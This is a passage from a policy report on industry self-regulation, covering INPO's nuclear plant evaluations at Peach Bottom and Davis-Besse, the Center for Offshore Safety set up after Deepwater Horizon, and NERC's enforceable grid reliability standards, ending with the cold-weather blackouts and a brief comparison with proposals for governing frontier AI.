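Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, ignored that pressure for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this in a letter to a committee of the company's board, and the company's president, John Austin (1988), sent the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining, and warned the company's two most senior executives. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985, found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5. The executives were so defensive at the closing meeting that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 a small team returned to check on progress, and Pate met the two executives privately about an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. In October INPO evaluated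 the plant again, found some improvement and changed the score to 4.

The NRC had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for staff errors, according to an NRC account of the plant's record. In June 1986 it criticised the plant's management in terms much like INPO's, and in November its chairman met the company's chief executive to express his concern. The company drew up improvement plans, but they did not change how the operators behaved.

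On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Lando Zech, the NRC's chairman, later called their inattention "pervasive" and said management had failed to correct it. Some operators had played video games, and the company's own investigators heard allegations that almost every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some time in the previous months.

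Pate's account of INPO's evaluations before the shutdown mentions poor standards and bad attitudes, but not sleeping operators. Crews have a strong reason to stay awake while inspectors are watching, so occasional inspections are a poor way to find out what happens on an ordinary night shift.

After the shutdown, INPO pressed the company's leaders harder. At the chief executive's request, it set up a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company blamed the plant and its operators for the trouble, while the panel and INPO traced it to headquarters. In August 1987, Pate bypassed the executives and told the board's committee on nuclear oversight that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The following month, INPO gave the plant another rating of 5.

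In October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the chief operating officer resisted letting INPO read the records of the internal investigation, but gave way after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to know the facts. The records included a report that everyone in the control room had once been asleep.

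Pate wrote to the board's committee on 11 January 1988, and INPO, unusually, asked for the letter to be made public. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). The NRC later gave the company the largest fine it had ever imposed on a utility, as it acknowledged in a letter to a state official (NRC (1988)).

INPO had seen Peach Bottom's decline more than two years before the shutdown, and the NRC came to agree that the operators were not the only ones at fault. But the plant ran for 15 months after INPO first gave it the lowest score, which people living nearby could not know about. INPO appealed to the board only after the government had closed the plant, when the company had to satisfy its critics before it could earn anything from the plant again.

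### Davis-Besse

INPO and the NRC both missed dangerous corrosion at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains the acid, and some had leaked through a crack. Only a thin lining of stainless steel was left to hold in the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems.

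The industry already knew about this kind of damage. INPO recounts that leaks of water containing boric acid had caused notable incidents since the early 1980s, and that some had corroded parts containing a reactor's pressure. The industry set up a programme in 1998 to research how such parts age, but INPO did not begin special inspections for the problem until 2003.

INPO's scores gave no clear warning either. INPO wrote in September 2007 that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. Davis-Besse therefore did not receive one in the four years before the discovery, even though that score is meant for plants whose margin of safety has shrunk substantially. Inspectors can base a score only on what they notice and what they learn from the plant's staff and data.

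INPO attributed the failure to the plant's safety culture, by which the industry means values and habits that put nuclear safety first. In 2002 it told every plant to discuss the case with all its managers and supervisors, to assess its own respect for safety periodically, and to investigate any unusual sign that nobody could readily explain. By 2007 every US plant had carried out the recommendations and INPO's teams had reviewed their work. This benefited people living near other reactors. Few trade associations could get a lesson to every company in an industry and then check that each had acted on it.

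The NRC's weaknesses were publicly known. In 1998 a GAO official told a hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999), that the NRC presumed a plant was safe if it ran as designed and obeyed the rules. The agency had repeatedly given owners more time to correct known faults, and had removed the assessment of management from its guidance to inspectors. GAO had studied three other plants, so its findings do not explain what went wrong at Davis-Besse. But two inspectors protect the public much better than one only if they tend to miss different things, and the findings suggest that INPO could not count on the NRC to catch what INPO missed.

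The shorter visits that INPO introduced in 2021 have the same problem. They reduce the effort spent on plants whose data look good, but a plant with hidden damage may also have good data.

### Why plants ran better

In the early 1980s a typical US plant had a capacity factor of about 63%, meaning that it produced 63% of the electricity it would have produced by running at full power all year. By 2007 the median had risen above 91%, according to INPO. Automatic shutdowns, in which a safety system stops the reactor, fell from about six a year at a typical plant to none at most plants. In 2010 Ellis put the starting figure at about seven. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels. In its part of the 2026 NRC report, INPO gives a median capability factor above 93%. That measure excludes losses outside management's control, so it is not strictly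 comparable with the 2007 capacity factor.

The improvement is large, but INPO's share of it is hard to measure. Every US nuclear operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with nonmembers, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The accident that led to INPO's creation also brought many other changes at the same time.

Federal regulation is one rival explanation. After Three Mile Island the NRC paid more attention to operator training and began to study the use of control-room simulators. It could also close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. GAO described the NRC as slow and patient, which counts against giving it most of the credit, but GAO had looked closely at three troubled facilities and did not measure the NRC's effect on the rest. The credit is also hard to divide because the NRC and INPO rely on each other. The NRC accepts training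 programmes that meet INPO's guidelines and are accredited by a separate board that INPO supports, and it uses operating data that INPO collects.

Changes of ownership may also have helped. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and some utilities sold their reactors to companies that ran several. A company that earns money only from the power it sells has a stronger reason to keep a reactor running than a monopoly whose customers cover its costs. A company with several reactors can also move good managers and methods between plants. INPO had 27 members in 2007 and has 22 now, which is consistent with consolidation.

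Competition cannot explain the earlier gains. INPO's chief executive, James Rhodes, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 1998 that the industry had been improving for more than a decade, and competitive markets were only just opening. He was not a neutral witness, but Peach Bottom's history also suggests that INPO was putting pressure on weak plants long before 1998.

Competition can also raise the median by closing the worst plants, even when no other plant improves. GAO cited an industry study in which as many as 37 sites were at risk because their power cost more than the expected market price. But the country had 103 reactors in 1998 and the liability scheme now covers 95, so closures since then can account for only a small part of the rise from 63% to over 90%.

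Operators would also have learned from experience without any club. Many US reactors were fairly new in the early 1980s, and engineers later had time to correct early faults. But some of that learning went through INPO. Members must report incidents to it, within six working days in the most urgent cases. INPO studies the reports and warns other plants, and every member must address the recommendations in its two highest grades of warning.

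The main generators, which turn a plant's steam power into electricity, show how this works. Between 1999 and 2003, serious generator failures doubled, and shutdowns caused by generators rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began special inspections in 2004 and reported by 2007 that the trend had stabilized. It suspended the inspections once performance improved, then began monitoring generators again in 2016 after reliability problems increased. This pattern suggests that INPO's attention made a difference, although INPO steps in when failures are unusually common, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

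INPO probably contributed to the better record, though nobody can say by how much. These figures also don't measure the risk of a severe accident, which is what outsiders most need to know. A plant that runs without interruption earns more, so its owner wants a high capacity factor whether or not it makes an accident less likely. Good maintenance often helps both earnings and safety, but stopping a reactor to look for corrosion costs money. David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the Senate hearing that only some of the indicators showed plants getting safer. Severe accidents are so rare that counting them is little help in judging whether INPO has changed the risk.

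INPO wants to halve the number of consequential equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level, but admits that this is proving difficult. Automatic shutdowns also increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years at a record low.

### What the public may not read

INPO's members agree not to give its reports to outsiders and to avoid using them in lawsuits. INPO says this confidentiality is necessary for candour. Reviewers depend on plant workers to tell them what is wrong, and workers may say less if a regulator, a journalist or an opposing lawyer can read their words. The company may also be more willing to accept a harsh judgment if nobody else will see it.

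Wahlström and colleagues offer some support for this view. They compared WANO's confidential reviews, which grew out of INPO's, with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments arrange the agency's reviews, and the results have often become public, which in practice tends to produce "a quite diplomatic report". But they relied on WANO's documents and discussions with its staff, and did not measure how frank the two kinds of review were.

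Despite the secrecy, the regulator has some access to what INPO finds. If INPO finds a violation that the law requires a company to report, it leaves the company to report it, but makes sure that the NRC is told if the company fails to. Under procedures that the NRC adopted in 1990, its inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations at the plant, but could not keep copies or use them as the basis for regulatory action. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting the evaluations for its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

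GAO found that the arrangement had reduced what the public could learn. The NRC issued about 90 public notices a year about potential safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one of these cases, relief valves at three plants had wrong settings, which could disable a safety system. INPO sent its warning to every utility but not to the public. Companies' own reports of individual incidents were already public, so the public mainly missed the judgment that a fault might affect many plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

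The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, had already gone to court to obtain INPO's reports. INPO had shared them with the NRC since 1982, according to the D.C. Circuit's 1991 ruling in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. The group asked the NRC for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records but exempts confidential commercial information. In the NRC's view, INPO had provided such reports voluntarily and in confidence.

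A trial court twice ruled for the NRC, and an appeals court reversed both rulings, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991). The NRC had won the second ruling by arguing that disclosure would create antagonism and make the agency less effective. The full appeals court then reheard the case and ruled for secrecy in the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). Under the court's rule, as summarized in the law journal ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public.

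The court kept a separate test, from a 1974 case, for information that companies must provide. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993). The distinction gave both the NRC and INPO a reason to prefer voluntary sharing, because the agency could see more information without a dispute and the industry could be more confident that outsiders would not see it. Plant evaluations were even better protected than the reports in the lawsuit, because the NRC did not keep copies that the public could request.

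Critics of this secrecy can point to severe reviews that were made public. Wahlström and colleagues mention a 1990s review of all the nuclear plants of Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, which led the company to shut several plants for long periods. The full text was available on the company's website. Two large Swedish utilities also published outside reviews of their operations after an incident at the Barsebäck plant in 1992. These examples show that a published review can lead to drastic action, but they do not prove that reviewers stay candid when their findings will be published, since the companies had chosen to have the reviews and may already have accepted that something was badly wrong.

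People outside the industry also lose an early warning. Senator Joseph Lieberman told the 1998 hearing that people in Connecticut were stunned when the state went from having some of the industry's best-run plants to having all four of its reactors on the NRC's list of problem plants. Steven Fetter, of the credit-rating firm Fitch, complained that investors had to rely largely on NRC decisions after the fact, and that markets then reacted more severely. Even if INPO's evaluators had had doubts about those plants sooner, neither residents nor investors could have found out.

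INPO could publish the scores and keep its interviews with workers private. Doing so would have told Peach Bottom's neighbours about the plant's score of 5 in early 1986. But publication would also give companies more reason to dispute bad scores, and it would give INPO's board, made up largely of those companies' chief executives, more reason to want lenient ones. Philadelphia Electric's executives disputed INPO's findings for years even though almost nobody outside the industry could see them.

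## Copying the nuclear model for offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. Eleven people died, and the spill was the worst in US waters. President Obama appointed a commission to recommend changes to offshore drilling, and in August two INPO officials attended one of its meetings. Bill Reilly, a co-chairman, said the commission might propose a body like INPO for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

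*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) blamed other companies and federal regulation as well as BP for the disaster. Transocean ran the rig and employed nine of the workers who died. Halliburton pumped in cement of a kind that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Federal rules included almost no requirements for testing the cement or for the pressure test that BP's staff misread on the day of the disaster. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate among offshore workers was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. Because the work was much the same, the commission attributed the difference to regulation and company culture.

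### An institute apart from the lobby

The commission wanted oil companies to set up a safety institute to supplement government oversight. The institute's staff, joined by experts on loan from member companies, would audit how each company managed safety. Companies might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. There were too many rigs and platforms to inspect at once, so the institute would start with the riskiest, such as those in very deep water. Members would also have to hold their contractors to the same rules.

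The government could make companies join as a condition of drilling, because it manages the seabed on the public's behalf. The commission proposed that any operator taking on a new or transferred lease be required to take part in the institute or agree to audits, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023). It also asked for stricter rules and an independent safety agency inside the Department of the Interior.

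The commission insisted on keeping the institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is the industry's main lobby and also writes its technical standards. The Interior Department had long turned API's standards into federal rules. People in the industry told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level almost every operator could already meet. API had also spent years resisting a rule requiring every operator to adopt a safety management system.

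Safety audits can conflict with a lobby's job, which is to argue against costly regulation, because a finding that a common practice is dangerous is an argument for regulating it. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby.

The commission thought an institute could work because oil companies could afford one and, as with nuclear utilities, an accident at the worst company could hurt them all. But nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few designs, while drillers keep moving to new geology with new equipment. The oil industry was also more fragmented, and its executives worried about antitrust claims and about revealing proprietary technology to competitors. The commission treated these differences as reasons to modify INPO's model and noted that nuclear utilities had also kept to themselves before Three Mile Island.

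### What made nuclear power unusual

James Ellis, who had headed INPO, was less hopeful that other industries could copy it. In a talk at Stanford, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), he listed four features of the industry: a single accident had transformed it, its utilities were regional and competed little, their technology was essentially identical, and they had no secrets or intellectual property to protect. His slides don't give the reasoning, but it is fairly clear how each feature makes peer review easier.

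Companies accept inspectors more readily after an accident that frightens all of them at once. Deepwater Horizon frightened oil companies too, but they could more easily treat it as somebody else's failure. National Geographic (2011) reported API's complaint that the commission had cast doubt on a whole industry after studying "a single incident". Oil companies had also kept drilling through years of smaller accidents, including 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009.

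Competition changes how a visiting inspector might use what he learns. A maintenance manager from a utility in Georgia can teach a plant in Ohio everything he knows without losing his employer a customer. But oil companies bid against one another for leases, so a company that helps a rival drill more reliably may be helping that rival outbid it next time.

Nuclear plants use similar technology, so an inspector can competently judge a plant other than his own, and his findings are useful elsewhere. Someone who has run one pressurized-water reactor will recognise when another is badly run, and a score of 3 means roughly the same thing at both plants. Offshore wells can differ in depth, pressure, rock and equipment, so it is harder to tell whether a crew is careless or has a difficult well.

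Michael Bromwich, then head of the federal offshore regulator, warned the commission that companies might not want peers to see confidential technical information. If reviewers have to stay away from the newest equipment, they will miss some of the risks it introduces.

The list is one experienced man's judgment, and parts of it are open to question. Electricity markets became more competitive from the late 1990s, yet every nuclear operator stayed in INPO, so weak competition may matter more for starting such a club than for keeping it going. Secrecy may also be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", and an auditor can examine how a company trains crews or handles a warning without learning where it expects to find oil.

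Ellis also credited the nuclear industry's choice of a strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and its ultimatum to utilities, which made membership mandatory. The oil industry did not require membership.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside API, against the commission's advice. At first only companies operating in deep water could be full members. In early 2015 the centre opened to every company working in federal waters, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*.

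Much of the centre's influence comes from a federal rule that predates the centre. In October 2010 the Interior Department adopted the rule, which API had resisted, requiring every operator to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS) for identifying hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), now the offshore safety regulator, explains in *Latest SEMs News* that one aim of the rule is to draw attention to the part that human error and poor organization play in accidents. Operators must have their systems audited within two years of starting and every three years after that, according to BSEE's *Analysis of 4th Cycle SEMS Audits and CAPs* (2024).

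The centre writes audit guides and accredits the private firms that carry out these audits. It is the only body that the federal government recognises for this purpose. Winter (2022), an API employee, counted five accredited firms in *Safety first, safety always*. The centre required its operator members to use an accredited firm when the law still let companies use their own qualified staff, as it did until 2015. The law then extended this club rule to non-members, so people who work or live near their platforms gained the same check.

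By the end of the first round, 86% of operators had shown through an audit that their system existed and was working, and at least 95% had used the centre's audit tools, according to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*. Operators send their audit results to BSEE, so it receives more than the NRC is allowed to keep from INPO's evaluations. But the consequences of those results vary a great deal. A company must give BSEE a plan to correct any deficiency, but the plan need not address the root cause.

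Members also send the centre data on accidents and near misses. It publishes yearly totals without naming companies, and one-page accounts, called Safety Shares, of particular incidents. API's *The Center for Offshore Safety* offers the audit guides and annual reports to anyone, and advertises certificates for offshore wind farms and for operations outside US waters.

The centre has few ways to punish a member. Membership is voluntary, and a company that lost it could keep drilling. BSEE issues the fines and orders.

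### Who joined, and who did not

By May 2016 the centre had 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 suppliers as members. About 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 suppliers and subcontractors worked in the Gulf, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). The National Academies suggested that dues, regular audits and having to share the results might be keeping others out. They also doubted that the public would trust a safety body that belonged to a lobby. They repeated the call for an independent organization. They went further than the commission by wanting membership to be a test of a company's fitness to operate offshore.

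Charlie Williams, the centre's director, replied that its members already accounted for a large share of offshore spending and working hours, and that other companies had free use of its guides. "Essentially, every SEMS audit has used our tools and methodology," he said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016).

His defence is good from the point of view of outsiders, who benefit whenever any operator uses a better guide. But companies had little reason to join, since the centre was giving away its most useful product. Hart Energy's *Safety First, Safety Always*, a sponsored article from 2021, lists the remaining advantages of membership, such as leading working groups, meeting regulators and contributing data. It does not list cheaper insurance, and non-members could join the working groups anyway.

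The centre responded in 2021 by ending its separate charge for API members and cutting the fee for other companies to $5,000 a year. INPO spends about $5m a year per member. The two figures are not fully comparable, because API's general dues now help support the centre, but $5,000 would not pay for much inspection. The lower price helped attract smaller operators, and by 2022 members accounted for about 75% of the hours worked offshore.

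Some important companies still did not join the centre. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog that follows the industry, reviewed the centre's report for 2024 and found only two drilling contractors among its members. Neither Transocean, which had run the Deepwater Horizon, nor Cox, the operator with by far the most violations that year, was a member. By contrast, dirtier chemical firms had tended to join Responsible Care, which at first did not audit them. An offshore operator with a poor record could use the centre's guides without joining, and an accident at that operator could still hurt the other companies.

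### What the safety record can show

API greeted the centre's first performance report enthusiastically. Green (2015), in *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* on API's website, wrote that members had no deaths, no losses of well control and no spills of 10,000 gallons or more in the Gulf in 2013. One good year is weak evidence about disasters that may be decades apart, and companies that already had strong safety programmes may have been the first to join.

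Bud's Offshore Energy compared the centre's later reports with BSEE's records and found that the centre had counted 3 of the 12 deaths from work accidents between 2020 and 2024. Six of the other nine occurred at non-members' facilities, which the centre's data exclude by design. Another occurred during work for a member, in a year for which the centre reported no deaths.

Members could therefore have had between four and six of the 12 deaths. If they were as safe as non-members, we would expect seven to nine, based on their share of the work. But four people died in a single helicopter crash at a non-member's platform, and without that crash the members' share of deaths is about what we would expect. These numbers are too small to judge the centre by.

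The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023), a larger review, was mildly favourable. It listed the centre among several improvements since 2010 that had together reduced the risk of a catastrophe, but it could not separate the centre's effect from that of the new regulator, better well-control training or the revision of more than 250 API standards. Trends in losses of well control were too erratic to interpret. Williams, by then a consultant to the centre, sat on the committee that wrote the review, a conflict of interest that the National Academies disclosed.

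The same review found large differences in how seriously companies took their safety systems. It also noted that the SEMS rule binds only operators, although contractors do at least 80% of the work offshore, and that the centre could not fix this. Some contractors have volunteered for audits, and operators must check that contractors' workers know their jobs, but the government cannot require a drilling contractor to have a safety system of its own.

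Bud's Offshore Energy, which wants the centre separated from API, still credits it with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading good practice. Russell Holmes, who ran the centre in 2022, claimed that offshore work in federal waters was the safest it had ever been. That may be true, but it would not show how much the centre had contributed.

### The parts left out

The centre copied INPO's emphasis on management, its regular audits and its sharing of lessons, but it left out most of what makes utility chief executives respond to INPO.

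| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every company that operates a commercial reactor | Companies responsible for 78% of offshore activity in 2024 |
| Parent body | None | API, the industry's main lobby |
| Inspectors | Its own staff and people on loan from other members | Private firms that it accredits |
| Result | A score, which the heads of other utilities hear | An audit report, which goes to the regulator |
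| Cost of leaving | Possible loss of insurance that a plant needs to operate | Loss of a few privileges |

Critics have concentrated on API, and independence from it would probably make the centre's reports more believable, but it would not give the centre any power over Cox or Transocean. The last row of the table probably explains more of the difference in authority between INPO and the centre. INPO's insurer expects a plant owner to belong to INPO or prove that it has equivalent oversight, and the commission found that no owner had ever tried the second option. Companies could still easily ignore an independent offshore centre with voluntary membership and free guides.

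Ellis's list helps to explain why oil companies did not build something stronger, though they were capable of expensive cooperation. In July 2010 four of the largest committed $1bn to a company that would keep equipment ready to contain a blown-out deepwater well. Other operators had to join or pay to use it, so the equipment was a club good. It is harder to limit the benefits of a rival's promise to be careful to members, and checking that promise requires competitors to let one another inspect their work.

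The government could have supplied the missing pressure by making membership a condition of a lease. Instead, it required audits of all operators, which was roughly the commission's alternative. This reached the operators least likely to volunteer, which matters more to outsiders than how many companies join the club, but it made the outcome depend on BSEE. The agency's own inspections usually last a day or less, and the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, complained in 2016 that BSEE left too much of the checking to outside auditors, according to the National Academies.

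## The North American Electric Reliability Corporation

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces rules for the companies that run large power plants and high-voltage lines. It began as a voluntary club of electric utilities, but Congress made its rules compulsory in 2005. By contrast, no law obliges a company to join the Center for Offshore Safety or to follow INPO's standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, supervises NERC's self-regulation. It must approve the rules and can review the penalties.

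### One grid with many owners

Hundreds of companies own parts of the grid, but the parts work together like a single machine. Generators across a region turn in step, and electricity spreads over every available line. If a line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines, which may overload and shut off too. A failure at one company can therefore black out several states within minutes.

In the chemical and nuclear industries, one firm's accident hurts the others mainly by alarming the public and regulators. On the grid, the harm spreads physically. A utility that saves money by letting trees grow into its lines can cut off power to the customers of a neighbouring utility that keeps its lines clear.

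A 1965 blackout in the Northeast affected 30 million people, according to icl.coop's *The watchdog for a reliable electric grid*. In June 1968 the utilities founded a council, NERC's predecessor, to prevent another. It drew up reliability criteria from its member organizations' proposals and relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest to get companies to follow them, as First and Faugust explain in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025). INPO also uses peer pressure, but an insurer backs it. The council had little to withhold, since a utility that ignored its criteria stayed connected to the grid and still benefited from other companies' care.

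Competition made this harder to sustain. A monopoly can usually charge its customers for extra precautions, while a company competing to sell power has to worry that its rivals will skip them. The West also had a major blackout in 1996, listed in the timeline in Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*. In 1997 a panel set up by the council recommended mandatory standards, and a Department of Energy task force reached a similar conclusion.

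The council redesigned itself on the model of the SROs in the securities industry, and in 1999 its board approved the text of a proposed law to give it binding powers. Associations of utilities, independent generators and large electricity consumers supported it. Firms have reason to ask for compulsion when they are willing to pay for precautions but fear that others will free-ride. Several bills in Congress included the text, but none passed.

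### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout across eight states and parts of Canada left more than 50 million people without power and cost about $10bn. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong, according to ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*.

Investigators found that companies had broken NERC's rules and that these violations contributed directly to the blackout. Power lines had touched trees. Operators lacked working alarms and other tools for seeing what was happening, and their training had not prepared them to respond in time. Investigators of earlier blackouts had found the same faults, so the industry already knew what to fix, but it had no way to make every company fix it.

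NERC then turned its policies into 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005. Compliance was still voluntary, "as a matter of good utility practice", in the words of NERC's chronology.

### What the 2005 law changed

In August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which included NERC's text almost word for word. The reliability section, now in Title 16 (Conservation) of the U.S. Code, requires FERC to certify a single body to write and enforce standards for the high-voltage grid. That body must be independent of the grid's companies, though those companies get a fair say in choosing its directors. FERC certified NERC in 2006.

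Every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid must obey the standards, so a company can no longer avoid them by staying out of the club. For years NERC's register listed 1,200 to 1,400 companies. It recently grew to more than 1,800, after FERC pressed NERC to register more owners and operators of wind and solar farms.

By law, NERC collects its fees from electricity users. This is unusual for an SRO, and it means a company under investigation cannot punish NERC by withholding its dues. FERC approves NERC's budget every year. The companies still have to pay for the tree-trimming, training and equipment that the standards require, unless they can pass the cost on.

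NERC must submit each standard to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on "a specific matter", but it cannot write the standard itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, can rewrite the rules of the SROs it supervises.

Six regional bodies carry out most of the audits and enforcement on NERC's behalf. When NERC fines a company, it sends FERC the record of the case, and the fine can take effect 31 days later. The company can ask FERC for a review within the first 30 days. FERC can also change a fine on its own initiative, or punish a company directly.

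NERC's guidelines allow fines of up to about $1.29m a day for each violation, or roughly $470m for one that lasts a year. A fine near the maximum would far outweigh the $50m a year that a firm in the invented industry gained by cheating. Fines can be far smaller, because the law requires them to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation. The one time FERC fully re-examined the evidence in a disputed case, it upheld a fine of $52,000. But Florida Power & Light paid $25m to settle possible violations connected with a 2008 blackout in Florida.

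Mandatory rules seem to have stopped trees from causing spreading blackouts. Since 2005, no such blackout has started with a tree touching a power line. The worst such contact, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and affected only one neighbouring system. First and Faugust, lawyers at FERC writing in their own names, acknowledge that luck may have played a part. The Florida blackout and another in the Southwest in 2011 began with human error, and in both cases operators again did not know enough about the state of their systems.

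Enforcement was clumsy at first. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and NERC prepared as much paperwork for trivial violations as for dangerous ones. In October 2009 it tried to reduce the backlog by sending 564 penalties to FERC at once. It has since concentrated on the riskiest violations, but FERC has refused to let it stop publishing the minor ones that companies record themselves. The public can therefore learn more about a utility's minor violations on the grid than about INPO's assessment of its nuclear plant.

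### How companies vote on a standard

A drafting team, which relies on experts lent by the industry, drafts each standard. Interested parties, including the companies that will have to obey the standard, then vote on the draft, which normally needs two-thirds of the vote to pass. If it fails, the team revises it and submits it to another vote. NERC's board has to adopt the standard before it goes to FERC.

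Industry voting on standards gives FERC the advice of people who know the equipment, but also gives companies a chance to weaken or delay rules that would cost them money. A recent standard on keeping wind and solar farms running through grid disturbances failed several ballots because voters disagreed about how many existing plants to exempt from expensive changes. It passed in 2024 after a conference and further revisions.

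In 2007 FERC approved 83 of NERC's first 107 proposed standards and ordered changes to 56 of those. NERC had expected most standards to take about a year, but they took an average of 21.7 months. By 2010 NERC had addressed only about 15% of the changes ordered in 2007. Companies complained that FERC was asking for too much at once and giving too little weight to NERC's expertise.

In one case voters blocked a change that FERC had ordered. In March 2010 FERC called this a misuse of the process and told NERC to change its rules. FERC later explained that NERC could choose how to meet an order but not whether to meet it. Since 2011 NERC's board has been able to hold a conference and then a new ballot that needs only 60% approval, or to have a standard drafted without the usual process. The board first used these powers in 2024. By 2016 NERC had dealt with 773 of 819 orders, so the backlog was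 temporary.

The law lets FERC take any action against NERC that is needed to make it comply, so Thomas (2026) goes too far in writing, in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately to an order. But FERC still has to wait for NERC to write the rule. That is a drawback of using NERC as a model for overseeing AI, as Google suggests in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026).

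### Four cold spells

Winter preparation is a harder test of NERC than tree-trimming, because for a decade NERC had no binding standard to enforce. In February 2011 cold weather shut down power plants across Texas and the Southwest, and grid operators had to cut power to customers. FERC and NERC published recommendations that August, and NERC began work on a standard.

In July 2013 a NERC committee ranked extreme weather as a "low priority". It concluded that the 2011 cold spell had only isolated effects on the high-voltage grid and that voluntary guidelines were enough. NERC dropped the project. First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps. The table shows how much generation was lost in each cold spell, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), and what NERC did next.

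| Cold spell | Generation lost | NERC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 29,700 MW | Began a standard, then dropped it in favour of guidelines |
| 2014 | 19,500 MW | More guidelines and training |
| 2018 | 15,800 MW | Began a new set of standards |
| 2021 | 61,800 MW | Submitted the first standards in June 2021 and stricter ones later |

Despite the guidelines, a third of plant owners and operators still had no provisions for winter, according to a survey cited in a 2019 report. From 8 to 20 February 2021, extreme cold hit Texas and neighbouring states. FERC and NERC's official report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that 1,045 generating units shut down, lost output or failed to start. For more than two days, the main Texas grid had an average of 34,000 MW of generation unavailable, equal to nearly half its record winter demand at the time.

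Operators in the region cut off 23,418 MW of demand to keep the system from collapsing, the largest controlled blackout in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

The main cause was frozen equipment at power plants. Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* reports the official finding that in 81% of the outages caused by freezing, the plant should have been able to run at the temperature it faced. A second cause was frozen equipment at gas wells and processing plants, which left gas-fired generators short of fuel. A NERC standard could have addressed the first problem but not the second, because the 2005 law covers the electric grid and not the gas industry.

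The industry had less reason to worry about frozen generators than about trees. A tree touching a power line can bring down a neighbouring utility's system. When a generator freezes, operators can protect the grid by cutting off customers, and generators that keep running may sell their power at a higher price. Most of the harm then falls on outsiders, and a committee that looks mainly for damage to the grid can easily underestimate that harm.

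FERC was also partly responsible for the delay. It could have ordered a winter standard after 2011 or 2014, as it did for solar storms in 2013 and physical attacks in 2014, but it left winter preparation to NERC.

### Winter standards since 2021

NERC submitted its first winter standards in June 2021, and FERC approved them that August. The standards required plant owners to have a cold-weather plan that included freeze protection, yearly inspections and training. First and Faugust trace the work on them to the 2018 cold spell, so NERC had begun to correct its mistake before the Texas blackouts, though too late to prevent them. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) traces the standards to the official report on the blackouts, but that report came out in November 2021, five months after NERC submitted the standards.

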